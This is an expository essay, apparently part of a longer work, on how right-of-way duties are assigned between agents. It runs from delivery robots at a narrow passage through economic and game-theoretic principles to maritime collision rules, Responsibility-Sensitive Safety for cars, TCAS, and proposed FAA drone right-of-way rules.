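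Picking the cheapest avoider to yield earns the firms a combined 6 per meeting, the most they can get. But it makes B wait every time, an objection that is strongest when the difference between the robots never changes. Suppose instead that A's crossing is worth 10 on half its trips and 2 on the rest, which still averages 6, while B's is always worth 4. Deciding trip by trip would send A on its valuable trips and B otherwise. Each robot would wait half the time, and the firms would earn 7 per meeting, compared with 6 if A always went.

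But only A's firm knows which kind of trip A is on. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's argument that this kind of ignorance should make courts stop trying to identify the cheaper avoider. He thought they couldn't do so reliably because technology keeps changing and nobody has an objective measure of social cost. Calabresi and Melamed offered a partial answer, which was to put the cost on the party that can most easily make a deal to correct the mistake if it turns out to be the wrong choice. That helps firms with time to negotiate, but not their robots at the passage.

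### The greatest ability to avoid harm

A duty to yield protects nobody if the agent that has it can't carry it out. A train may need a kilometre to stop, while a person at a level crossing can stop in one step, so the person has to wait. In the earlier example of the lorry and the car, some ways of dividing the braking between them were impossible because the lorry's brakes were too weak.

The argument that the agent with better brakes should yield is much weaker when both agents can stop comfortably. A has better brakes this morning, but B's are good enough. Making A wait because of its brakes would give up A's crossing, worth 6, to save B's, worth 4.

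It would also discourage firms from buying good brakes. Suppose the robots had equal brakes and took turns, so that B's firm earned 2 per meeting. If the firm then fitted better brakes, B would have to wait every time and the firm would earn nothing, so it would do better to keep the old ones.

One reply is to put the duty to yield on the firm that could most cheaply fit good brakes, whether or not it has done so. A firm would then gain nothing by neglecting its robot. But A cannot tell in a few seconds what B's firm could have bought. It is more practical to require every robot to meet a minimum braking standard, and to assign the duty by ability only when one of them cannot stop.

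### Protection of the more vulnerable

Suppose A is so heavy that it would lose only 2 in a crash, while B is light and would lose 200. Going is worthwhile for A unless the chance that B goes is at least 75%, but it is worthwhile for B only if the chance that A goes is below 2%. Without a rule, B therefore has to take nearly all the care to avoid a crash. Calabresi and Melamed note that when the state does not choose between conflicting interests, "might makes right". Placing the duty to yield on the sturdier party corrects for this.

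American traffic law gives pedestrians this kind of protection. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model law that states adapt. The code requires drivers to take due care not to hit pedestrians or people on human-powered vehicles, whatever its other provisions permit. For automated cars, the paper proposes three rules in order of priority: keep the duty of care to every road user, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code.

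They do not want cars to choose whichever collision would do the least harm. They cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection that such a car might aim for a cyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive. The more careful cyclist would then be in more danger, much as the firm that bought better brakes would have to wait more often.

The vulnerability principle also conflicts with the ability principle at the level crossing, where the person is far more fragile than the train but is the only one who can stop in time. Nor does it determine who should yield when both agents are equally fragile, as with A and B, who would each lose 20.

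### Greater urgency or value

At the passage, the robot whose crossing is more valuable also loses more by yielding, because waiting is worth 0 to both. But an ambulance that can take an equally quick parallel street loses nothing by yielding, however urgent its errand is.

The firms also have to agree on whose interests count. A's crossing is worth more to the firms this morning, but those figures don't include the interests of the patient waiting for B's medicine. If the firms count those interests, B should probably go first.

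The law already makes some allowance for urgency. D'Amato and colleagues cite *People v. Morris*, a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". This defence, called necessity, excuses a driver who breaks a traffic rule, but it does not oblige anyone else to yield. Other drivers usually cannot tell that a speeding car has a patient inside, which is why ambulances have sirens.

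The same vehicle's urgency may vary from trip to trip. AIhub describes a car that would put punctuality before saving fuel on the way to an important meeting but might do the reverse on a leisure trip. Another car could not detect the difference, and if it relied on the first car's reports, the first car might report every trip as urgent. When two ambulances meet, both are urgent, so the firms would still need another principle.

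### Earlier arrival

In *Normative expectations* (2012), the economist Robert Sugden describes driving to work across a bridge too narrow for two vehicles to pass. It has no priority signs, but drivers seem to follow a clear rule. When two vehicles approach from opposite ends with clear road between them, the one nearer the bridge keeps its speed and the other slows down. Sugden calls this the first-on rule, and he thinks it mostly enforces itself, because both drivers suffer if they meet in the middle, whichever of them backs up.

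In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) showed that a difference between two sides can settle a contest even if it affects neither what each side stands to gain nor who would win a fight. One such difference is which animal found a resource first. Maynard Smith and Parker looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can beat once the whole population uses it.

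The same argument works at the passage. Suppose each robot arrives first at half of their meetings, and both can tell which one did. Let A go with probability p when it arrives first and with probability q when it arrives second. If B follows the first-on rule, B waits when A is first and goes when A is second. A's expected payoff per meeting is then

½ × 6p − ½ × 20q = 3p − 10q.

This is highest when p = 1 and q = 0, so A does best to follow the rule too. It earns 3 by following it, loses 7 by always going and gets 0 by always waiting. For B the expression is 2p − 10q, so B also does best to follow the rule and earns 2. Arrival order serves the same purpose as the fair traffic light described earlier but requires no installation.

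The opposite rule, under which the second to arrive goes first, is just as stable. A would then get 3q − 10p and do best to go only when it came second. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contests with such a difference typically have two stable rules, each the reverse of the other. In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein add that either rule is stable only if fighting does enough damage. If a collision merely let through whichever robot pushed harder, the second to arrive would have no reason to wait.

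So the calculation cannot explain why drivers let the first one through. Sugden argues that people carry conventions over from one situation to another. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) quotes him recalling that when he first came to the bridge, he guessed the rule from "first come, first served".

Arrival order is hard to judge when the robots arrive at almost the same time. Suppose both robots believe they were first at a fraction e of meetings, and both believe they were second at another fraction e. When A thinks it was first, the chance that B thinks so too is 2e. A still gains by going as long as 2e is below 3/13, and B as long as it is below 1/6, the same thresholds as in the mixed equilibrium. The rule could therefore be very unsafe, with crashes at almost one meeting in twelve, and both firms would still have a reason to follow it.

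Two robots can still disagree about which goes first if arrivals within half a second of each other count as a tie. One may measure a gap of 0.49 seconds and the other 0.51, so only the first applies the tie-breaker. A single sensor at the passage would prevent this by admitting whichever robot it detects first and signalling the other to wait.

A robot already inside the passage has a stronger claim to proceed than one that only reached the entrance first, because the robot inside can yield only by backing out. But a claim based on position can conflict with other rules. The NZ Herald reported a standoff on a one-way bridge near Queenstown, where a sign required traffic from the southern end to give way. Three cars from that end were nearly across when a bus entered from the other end and blocked their way. Neither side would back up, and by the time police arrived, 48 cars were waiting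 behind them. The cars should not have been on the bridge according to the sign, but a rule based on position would have required the bus to let them finish crossing.

The right to go first also needs a limit. When Sugden's bridge is busy, vehicles follow one another across and drivers on the other side have to wait for a gap. If A's firm sent forty robots in a convoy, B could wait a long time. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) describes a similar limit in a Yorkshire fishing village. The first person on a stretch of shore after high tide could gather driftwood and mark each pile with two stones, but lost the claim to any pile still there after two more high tides. The one-minute deadline suggested earlier for a parked robot works the same way.

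### Responsibility for creating the danger

Even given Coase's argument, people have good reasons to care who caused a problem. If drivers who create danger have to deal with it, they have an incentive not to create it. The Uniform Vehicle Code bars a driver from leaving a lane until it is safe, and from following another car too closely. Both rules put the duty on the driver whose choice would make an otherwise normal situation dangerous. Leung and colleagues' merging car had to yield for a similar reason.

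This works because drivers already agree on what counts as normal driving, such as staying in their lanes. The passage has no agreed norm like this. A and B are approaching in the same way and would contribute equally to a collision.

Blame is also a poor guide to who should yield in an emergency. If a car with failed brakes runs a red light, its driver may be entirely to blame, but only the other driver can prevent the crash, and blame can be assigned later from the recordings. D'Amato and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars associated with the company Mobileye. It requires a car to avoid others that are behaving improperly, as long as it can do so without coming too close to anyone else.

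### A public convention

The firms could instead choose an arbitrary rule, such as letting eastbound robots go first. Both robots can read a compass, neither can easily fake its direction, and the rule always gives exactly one of them priority.

The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how such a rule can persist. People follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, and given that expectation, following it suits them too. His theory does not require anyone to have made an agreement, even a tacit one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In passages that Collins quotes, Sugden explains that once noticeably more people follow one rule than any other, newcomers have a reason to join them, so the rule that catches on fastest tends to become the convention. English drivers, for example, keep left because they have all seen one another do it.

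Robots from different firms may have no such shared experience, so someone has to publish the rule. Their owners may also dislike a rule that makes their own robots yield. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a rational player could "discipline himself to accept the lesser share" if an arbitrary clue pointed that way. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Crawford and colleagues, two players earned money only if they picked the same option. When the options paid both players equally, the label "X" helped them coordinate. When one player stood to gain even slightly more than the other, the label had almost no effect.

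In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025) review that result and their own earlier work. In the earlier work, players claimed discs worth money on a grid and got nothing if they claimed the same one. Players tended to claim the discs nearer to them, which helped them avoid clashes. This tendency was weaker when an equal split was impossible and one player would get £6 and the other £5.

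In their new experiment, Isoni and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a player kept the value of every disc that only they had claimed. Claiming every disc could then never leave a player worse off, but more than half the players did so in only 4 of the 24 games. Most of the others claimed one of the shares in the most equal split available.

When players could negotiate, they used arbitrary cues mainly to break ties. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* that players tended to agree on splits that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible, even when the positions of the objects suggested a different split. If two splits were equally good by that standard, they often chose by position. The firms at the passage might react similarly, and would probably accept a compass direction more readily as a tie-breaker than as the reason why B never crosses.

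A convention can also preserve an unfair or wasteful arrangement. If every robot expects the bigger firm's robots to go first, the smaller firm's robots do best to wait, and their waiting confirms the expectation. Maynard Smith and Parker call a stable rule paradoxical if the side with less to gain wins. A rule that B always goes first would be paradoxical. It earns only 4 per meeting, but neither robot could do better by abandoning it alone.

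In one of their models, where the winner is whoever persists longer, a population that initially ignores the difference in stakes can evolve a rule favouring the side with more to gain, but not one favouring the side with less. This is mildly reassuring about new conventions, but it doesn't help a population already stuck with a bad one. The main advantage of a published rule is that its publisher can change it for everyone on the same day.

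### Always being the one to wait

A robot may accept waiting today because it expects to go tomorrow. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) argued that Maynard Smith and Parker had overlooked what happens when this expectation disappears. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. An animal without a territory will probably never breed if it always respects ownership, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

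The effect arises from any difference, such as adult size, that makes some individuals permanent losers from some point in their lives. A rule favouring older animals avoids the problem because the young can expect to grow old, but a rule favouring the young does not. Speckled wood butterflies may be able to respect ownership because the patches of sunlight they hold on the forest floor soon vanish and new ones appear, so a butterfly without one now may have one in two hours.

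So far, waiting has been worth 0 to B, but it could be worth less if B never gets through and its firm is about to lose its delivery contract. If B estimates a one-in-four chance that A will back down, going in has an expected payoff of ¼ × 4 − ¾ × 20 = −14. A firm that loses more than 14 each time its robot waits would do better to send it in. Firms usually have options that a bird without a territory lacks, such as finding another route or complaining to the landlord. If a firm has no such option, always making its robot wait is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem.

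### Equal turns

Taking turns avoids this danger, because B is never more than one meeting away from crossing. It also doesn't require either firm to know what the other's trips are worth. For a business with deadlines, a predictable turn may be worth more than a vague promise of fair treatment.

The drawback of taking turns is that the robot with less at stake goes as often as the one with more. Like the fair traffic light, taking turns earns the firms an average of 5 per meeting, compared with 6 if A always goes, and the loss would be greater if the robots' stakes differed more. The firms could reduce the loss by giving A two turns for each of B's, but they would have to agree on the ratio.

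Taking turns also requires a shared record. If A's log misses one meeting, both robots may think it is their turn and crash. Robots that meet only once have no record. A public coin toss could replace the record, as could the rule in Cai and colleagues' protocol that gives priority to the car that has gone longest without progress.

### The principles compared

The table applies the five questions to the passage. The value column shows what the firms would earn per meeting if the facts each principle depends on stayed as they were this morning. The value for earlier arrival assumes that each robot arrives first half the time.

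| Principle | Can both robots tell? | Always picks exactly one? | Can a robot fake it? | Value per meeting | Who waits over time? | Who waits this morning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of yielding | No, costs are private | Unless costs are equal | Easily | 6 | B | B |
| Greatest ability | Partly | Unless abilities are equal | Yes, by acting sluggish | 4 | The better-equipped robot | A |
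| Protecting the vulnerable | For people, usually; for cargo, rarely | No | Sometimes | No answer | The sturdier agent | No answer |
| Urgency or value | Only with a trusted signal | No, both may be urgent | Easily | 4 by urgency, 6 by value | Robots on routine trips | A by urgency, B by value |
| Earlier arrival | With a shared sensor | Except in near-ties | Hard, but robots may race | 5 | The robot that tends to arrive later | A |
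| Creating the danger | Often only afterwards | No | Sometimes | No answer | The more careless agent | No answer |
| Equal turns | With a shared record | Yes | Hard with a shared record | 5 | Both equally | B |
| Public convention (eastbound first) | Yes | Yes | Hard | 6 | Westbound robots | B |

Principles that take account of a trip's value depend on information that only one firm has, while those that both robots can easily check take little or no account of value. The firms can partly escape this trade-off by considering value when they set a rule in advance, then giving the robots a rule that is easy to check. For example, before the robots start work, the firms could study a year of deliveries. If they found that eastbound trips were usually worth more, they could put up a sign giving eastbound robots priority. The rule would be wrong on some trips, perhaps including this morning's,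 but both robots would always know what it was.

### Who should act and who should pay

A principle that picks the right robot to wait may put the loss on the wrong firm. In Coase's example, a farmer should leave his land unplanted because that costs him only $2, while a rancher's cattle would do $3 of damage to the crop. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he would be willing to pay the farmer between $2 and $3 not to plant, so the rancher would bear the loss even though the farmer gives way.

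Calabresi and Melamed separate these two decisions in their analysis of a polluter and a neighbour. Their four rules differ in which side has the right and whether the other side can override it by paying compensation that an outside authority sets. Here A corresponds to the polluter, B to the neighbour, and going first to polluting. The results assume that the firms can bargain freely and that the authority measures their losses correctly.

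| Rule | What happens | A's firm gets | B's firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may go first only if B's firm consents | A's firm buys consent for a price between 4 and 6 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| A may go first but must compensate B's firm | A goes and its firm pays 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A may go first without paying | A goes | 6 | 0 |
| B's firm may make A wait but must compensate A's firm | B's firm will not pay 6 for a crossing worth 4, so A goes | 6 | 0 |

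B waits under all four rules, but its firm may earn nothing or as much as 6. If the firms could not bargain, A would wait instead under the first rule, and the total would fall to 4.

Making one side act and the other pay can answer several of the earlier objections. If A has to wait because it has better brakes, B's firm could cover the loss, so A's firm wouldn't lose earnings for buying good brakes. If a driver with priority has to swerve around a driver who ran a red light, the one who ran it can pay for the damage. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a factory that was burning cheap coal before wealthy people built houses nearby. Under their fourth rule, the homeowners could force the factory to use cleaner coal if they paid for the change. The payment would respect the factory's claim to have been there first.

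Payment also affects how often the conflict arises. Shavell points out in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* that someone who is liable only for carelessness will keep increasing a risky activity until more of it brings them no further benefit, even though careful people still have accidents. Similarly, if A has priority for free, its firm will send it through even when the crossing is worth only 1 and B loses 4 by waiting. If A's firm had to pay B's firm that 4, it would send A through only for crossings worth more than 4.

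## How sea, road and air law turn a principle into a rule

Suppose the two firms put up the sign that gives eastbound robots priority. B must now wait, but the programmer at B's firm still has to decide how far from the passage the duty to wait begins, whether B may creep forward in the meantime, and how long B has to wait if A breaks down halfway. The sign also leaves open whether A should carry on, stop or back out if B enters anyway.

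A usable rule has to define when the duty to yield begins, which agent must yield, what yielding requires, what the other agent must do meanwhile, and when these roles end. Maritime law covers these points more fully than road or air law, probably because a ship cannot stop quickly and its crew has to decide early.

### Who gives way at sea

Britain and France had a common set of collision rules by 1864, and more than 30 countries adopted them. The current version, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which sailors call the COLREGs, dates from 1972. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* presents the COLREGs alongside the American rules for inland waters.

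When two ships in sight of each other risk colliding, the rules usually make one the give-way vessel, which must keep out of the way, and the other the stand-on vessel, which must keep its course and speed. The roles depend on how the ships meet:

- Rule 13 covers overtaking. A ship that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam (the line straight out from its side) gives way.
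- Rule 14 covers two powered ships meeting head-on. Both turn right, so that they pass left side to left side.
- Rule 15 covers two powered ships whose paths cross. The one that has the other on its right gives way, and should avoid passing in front.

The head-on rule has no stand-on vessel. At the passage, one robot had to wait because there was room for only one, but two ships on open water can both turn. They then collide only if one turns right and the other left, so a shared convention about direction is enough to keep them apart.

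At night, a crew can tell its role from the other ship's lights. A powered ship at least 12 metres long carries a red light on its left side, a green light on its right and a white light at the stern. Each coloured light covers 112.5 degrees from dead ahead on its own side, and the stern light covers the remaining 135 degrees. On a crossing course, a watchkeeper who sees the other ship's red light must give way, and one who sees green stands on. A watchkeeper who can see only the white stern light is overtaking.

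Several rules also cover cases of doubt. A crew unsure whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is one, and a crew unsure whether it is overtaking must assume it is and give way.

Rule 18 ranks vessels by what they are doing. Vessels that cannot manoeuvre because something has gone wrong rank highest, along with vessels whose work restricts their movement, such as dredgers and cable-layers. Fishing vessels come next, then sailing vessels, then ordinary powered ships. A vessel generally keeps out of the way of those ranked above it. The rule mostly follows the ability principle, but it uses visible categories instead of measured turning circles. The definitions make the categories harder to abuse. For example, a boat trailing a few fishing lines that don't restrict its movements does not count as fishing.

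The ranking has exceptions. A sailing boat must keep clear of a cargo ship it is overtaking, and it must not impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside a narrow channel. Urgency does not raise a vessel's rank. On American inland waters, a rescue boat may flash red and yellow lights, but its crew must follow the ordinary rules and must not presume that the emergency gives them priority.

### What each ship has to do

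The duty begins when there is a risk of collision. The classic sign is that the other ship gets closer while its compass bearing barely changes. The give-way vessel must then take "early and substantial action" under Rule 16. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, and a series of small changes should be avoided. A turn of five degrees might be enough to avoid the collision, but the other crew could easily miss it and conclude that the ship was not giving way.

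The stand-on vessel's duty changes as the ships approach. Rule 17 has three stages:

1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer avoid a collision by itself.

The last stage is a backup duty, which is what the agent with priority must do if the other fails to yield. BoatUS, an American boat owners' association, illustrates the need for this duty with an old verse about Johnny O'Day, who died insisting on his right of way.

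Rule 13 keeps an overtaking ship the give-way vessel until it is past and clear of the other ship. Suppose a fast ship passes a slow one on the slow ship's right. Once the fast ship is level with the slow one's bow, it is ahead and to the right, where a ship with priority would be in a crossing. Without Rule 13, the crews could reassign the roles at that point, and the fast ship would gain priority by getting halfway past.

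In fog, when ships can detect each other only by radar, neither is the stand-on ship. Under Rule 19, each must take avoiding action in ample time if a close encounter is developing, and should generally avoid turning left for a ship ahead. A crew that cannot see another ship has little reason to trust that the other ship has noticed theirs. The COLREGs define "in sight" as visual observation, which raises the question of whether an autonomous ship's camera counts.

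### A crossing in numbers

A ferry is heading north at 16 knots and a loaded tanker is heading west at 12. (A knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour.) Fifteen minutes before they would meet, the ferry is 4 nautical miles south of the point where their paths cross and the tanker is 3 miles east of it. They are 5 miles apart and get a mile closer every three minutes. From the ferry, the tanker stays 37 degrees to the right of the bow, and from the tanker, the ferry stays 53 degrees to the left. Because these bearings are steady, the ships will collide, and the ferry must give way because the tanker is on its right.

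Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, note that ships have large inertia and respond slowly, so software has to anticipate danger well in advance. Their planner decides which ships to avoid from two quantities, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance at that point (DCPA). If r is the tanker's position relative to the ferry and v is its relative velocity, then

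TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|² and DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|.

Twelve minutes before the collision, r is (2.4, 3.2) miles and v is (−12, −16) knots, with east and north as the positive directions. TCPA is therefore 80/400 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and DCPA is zero. If the ferry now turns 30 degrees to the right without slowing, v becomes (−20, −13.9) knots. DCPA rises to 1.26 miles, and the ferry passes safely behind the tanker.

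The ferry's turn gives less passing distance the later it is made. Six minutes before the collision, the turn gives 0.63 miles. Three minutes before, it gives 0.32 miles, or about 585 metres, which is not much between large ships. Both figures assume that the ferry turns instantly, so the real distances would be smaller.

Now suppose the tanker, with its rudder hard over, travels another half mile west before it has turned north. It covers that distance in 2.5 minutes, so any later turn will not keep it off the ferry's path. The ferry is nimbler and needs only 0.2 miles to turn clear of the tanker's path, which it covers in 45 seconds. (Both figures ignore the size of the ships, so the real limits come sooner.)

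| Time to collision | Distance apart | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 8 miles | The bearing is steady. The ferry must keep clear and the tanker must hold on. |
| 12 minutes | 4 miles | The ferry turns 30 degrees right, which would give a gap of 1.26 miles. |
| 9 minutes | 3 miles | If the ferry has not turned, the tanker sounds at least five short blasts and may act. |
| 2.5 minutes | 0.83 miles | This is the tanker's last chance to keep clear by its own turn. |
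| 45 seconds | 0.25 miles | This is the ferry's last chance. After it, the tanker must act. |

The COLREGs set the order of the duties but give no times or distances for them, so each crew has to judge when early action is due and when the other ship has failed to take it.

If the tanker's crew acts at nine minutes, they should turn right. The tanker is then 1.8 miles from the ferry's path and uses half a mile in turning, so it ends up heading north, 1.3 miles from that path. A left turn would take it south, into the water the ferry will enter if it turns right late. Rule 17 therefore requires a powered stand-on vessel not to turn left for a ship on its left, if circumstances allow.

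### Why the stand-on ship may now act earlier

Under the previous rules, from 1960, the tanker was not allowed to act at nine minutes. It had to hold its course until the ferry could no longer avoid the collision alone, which was 45 seconds before impact. The tanker's own last chance to avoid it had passed nearly two minutes earlier. The problem grew worse as ships became larger and slower to turn. The tanker's crew also had to guess how quickly the ferry could turn to know when their own duty began. A wrong guess could lead them to break the rule by acting too soon or hit the ferry by waiting too long.

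The 1972 rules kept the stand-on vessel's duty to act at the last moment and added permission to act earlier. This makes the stand-on vessel less predictable, and both ships could now act at the same time. A ferry captain who expects the tanker to turn also has less reason to turn first. To limit these risks, the rules let the tanker act early only once the ferry is visibly failing to act, and they still require the ferry to give way after the tanker has acted.

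The permission helps only if the tanker's crew can recognise in time that the ferry is failing to act. If ferries routinely turned two minutes before a collision, the crew could not tell a late ferry from one with nobody on watch until it was too late to avoid the collision themselves. The tanker's backup duty therefore depends on the ferry's duty to act early.

### When a ship may break the rules

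Rule 2(b) allows ships to depart from the other rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. If two ships meet head-on and one has rocks close to its right side, turning right would wreck it, so its crew may have to slow down or stop instead. The exception does not cover a captain who turns left merely to save fuel.

Under Rule 2(a), following the other rules does not excuse a crew that neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". A captain can be at fault for obeying a rule too rigidly as well as for breaking one. This is sensible for people, but it leaves a programmer with an open-ended list of exceptions.

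### Ships without a crew

In 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships that can operate autonomously or by remote control. The code is based on the understanding that an autonomous ship has no privilege over a conventional one, and it does not give autonomous ships their own place in the Rule 18 ranking, which could have required conventional ships to keep clear of them. An autonomous ship's navigation system should be able to avoid collisions in accordance with the COLREGs. Its decisions to change course or speed should be timely, and its actions should not create another intolerable risk.

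Under the code, every such ship should also have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if other people are. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.

If the ship can no longer operate within its specified limits, it should enter a pre-planned fallback state that avoids harm to other ships. Under the code, the ship should notify its crew and remote operators when this happens. A nearby ship's crew would want to know as well, since a vessel that cannot manoeuvre goes to the top of the Rule 18 ranking. The operators should also keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, so that investigators could find out why if the ferry failed to turn.

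The code is not mandatory, but governments were invited to apply it from 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*.

Designers still have to translate words such as "timely" and "early" into numbers. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) write the give-way duty as a formula with time limits. If an encounter lasts at least a time tₚ, the ship must make the required change of course within a further tₘ and be off the collision course within 2tₘ.

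A formula of this kind is also true when no encounter occurs, so software could pass tests without ever meeting another ship. Müller and colleagues therefore search for movements of a second ship that first create an encounter and then cause the software to break the rule. Adding these cases to the training made the software comply more consistently in simulations with two ships. But the second ship always follows its own rules, and the formulas cover only the give-way role, so the training does not prepare a ship that should hold its course for another that fails to give way.

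### Priority on the road

The usual rule for a crossroads without signs resembles Rule 15. When two cars arrive at about the same time, the driver who has the other on the right gives way. In countries that drive on the right, this gives the yielding driver extra room to stop, because a car from the right crosses their path on the far side of the junction. The rule is less helpful when cars arrive from all four sides at once, because every driver must then give way to another.

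Traffic laws usually require one driver to yield but do not give the other a right to go first. If they did, a driver with priority who could easily have braked might claim a right to hit the other car. The driver with priority still has the general duty to take care. D'Amato and colleagues cite a California case holding that ordinary care includes swerving or changing course when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. This duty is similar to the backup duty in Rule 17, but is not divided into stages.

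Even a clear role can have exceptions. In Florida, courts presume that a driver who rear-ends another car was negligent. The driver can rebut this by showing that their own car had a mechanical failure, or that the car in front stopped unexpectedly or illegally, or changed lanes suddenly. An automated car has to take such facts into account before a crash, while judges can weigh them months afterward.

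### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to express the duty of care mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted rules that match how people interpret the law, do not make cars so defensive that they block traffic, and let engineers prove that a car follows them. Test driving alone would take too long. They estimate that it would take about 30 billion miles to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours, and that a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

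No car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from hitting it. The goal of RSS is instead a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the distance is about 63 metres. Cutting the response time to half a second reduces it to 43.

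When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. It must react within ρ, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B. Two cars that meet head-on must both brake, but RSS allows the one in its correct lane to brake more gently. The division is unequal, as it was for the lorry and the car earlier, but here it depends on which car is in the wrong lane.

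One RSS principle is that right of way is given, not taken. At a junction, the car with priority may assume that the other car will stop, as long as the other car still can. If the other car can no longer stop in time, the car with priority must brake if it can, even if it has a green light and the other car has run a red.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye use the word "utopia" for the claim that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. The proof begins at the last moment when the gap between two cars is still safe. The formula for a safe gap allows for the worst that both cars may do while the rear car reacts and brakes. If both stay within those limits, the gap cannot shrink to zero. The same argument applies each time a gap becomes dangerous.

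The guarantee fails if a front car on good tyres brakes harder than B. A larger B would allow for this but would require the rear car to keep further back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want manufacturers to settle values such as B with regulators, who would in effect decide how much of the duty each driver bears. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the RSS following distance is considerably greater than the law requires. They warn that demanding too much space could rule out a feasible swerve when a car has duties to several road users.

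Hidden road users are a harder problem. Suppose a child could step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². The car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 33 kilometres per hour or less. A faster-moving child, such as one on a bicycle, might require a lower speed, and a car that allowed for every possibility would hardly move. RSS therefore assumes that hidden people and vehicles move no faster than some reasonable speed, so a car can follow RSS and still hit somebody who moves faster than that.

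### Priority in the air

American air law gives aircraft in distress priority over all others. When aircraft of different kinds converge, balloons have priority over everything else, and gliders have priority over powered aircraft. Roughly, the less a pilot can do to get out of the way, the higher the aircraft's priority. If two aeroplanes converge, the one on the left gives way, and if they meet head-on, both turn right. When two aircraft are approaching to land, the lower one goes first, but its pilot may not use this rule to cut in front of an aircraft on final approach.

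These rules assume that pilots can see each other in time. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each get a nautical mile closer every four seconds. Large airliners therefore carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance and altitude from the replies. It tells the pilots to climb or descend about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude.

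When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must choose opposite directions. Each estimates how much separation it would gain by climbing and by descending, and normally picks the better option. The first to choose sends the other a message that restricts its choice. If the first has decided to climb, for example, the other must not choose to pass above it. If both choose the same direction before either has received the other's message, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its choice.

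The aircraft address has nothing to do with safety or fairness, but few airlines would object to its use, because both aircraft have to manoeuvre anyway and climbing is about as much of a burden as descending. At the passage, however, an identity number would make the same robot wait every time.

### Drones and aircraft that do not broadcast

TCAS can give advice about an aircraft that has a suitable transponder but no TCAS, although the two aircraft cannot coordinate. It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder. A similar gap led to a dispute over a proposal that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. According to a later FAA notice, these drones would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft was broadcasting its position, using ADS-B Out or an approved alternative,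 or another exception applied.

*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the other exceptions. Crewed aircraft would keep priority when arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* supports the rule, arguing that it could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection, agriculture and deliveries by letting operators fly drones without a separate waiver for each kind of mission. Another argument is cost. A small drone can pick up a broadcast with a lightweight receiver, but it needs cameras, radar or other sensors to find an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. If buying a transmitter for the aircraft costs less than adding such sensors to every drone, it may be cheaper to have the pilot prevent the collision.

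The proposal would also give pilots a reason to broadcast, since those who chose not to would usually lose priority. In AIN (2026), O'Brien of Reliable Robotics, a company that develops automated flight systems, wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B Out and suggests rebates to help owners buy it. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out for all operations below 500 feet.

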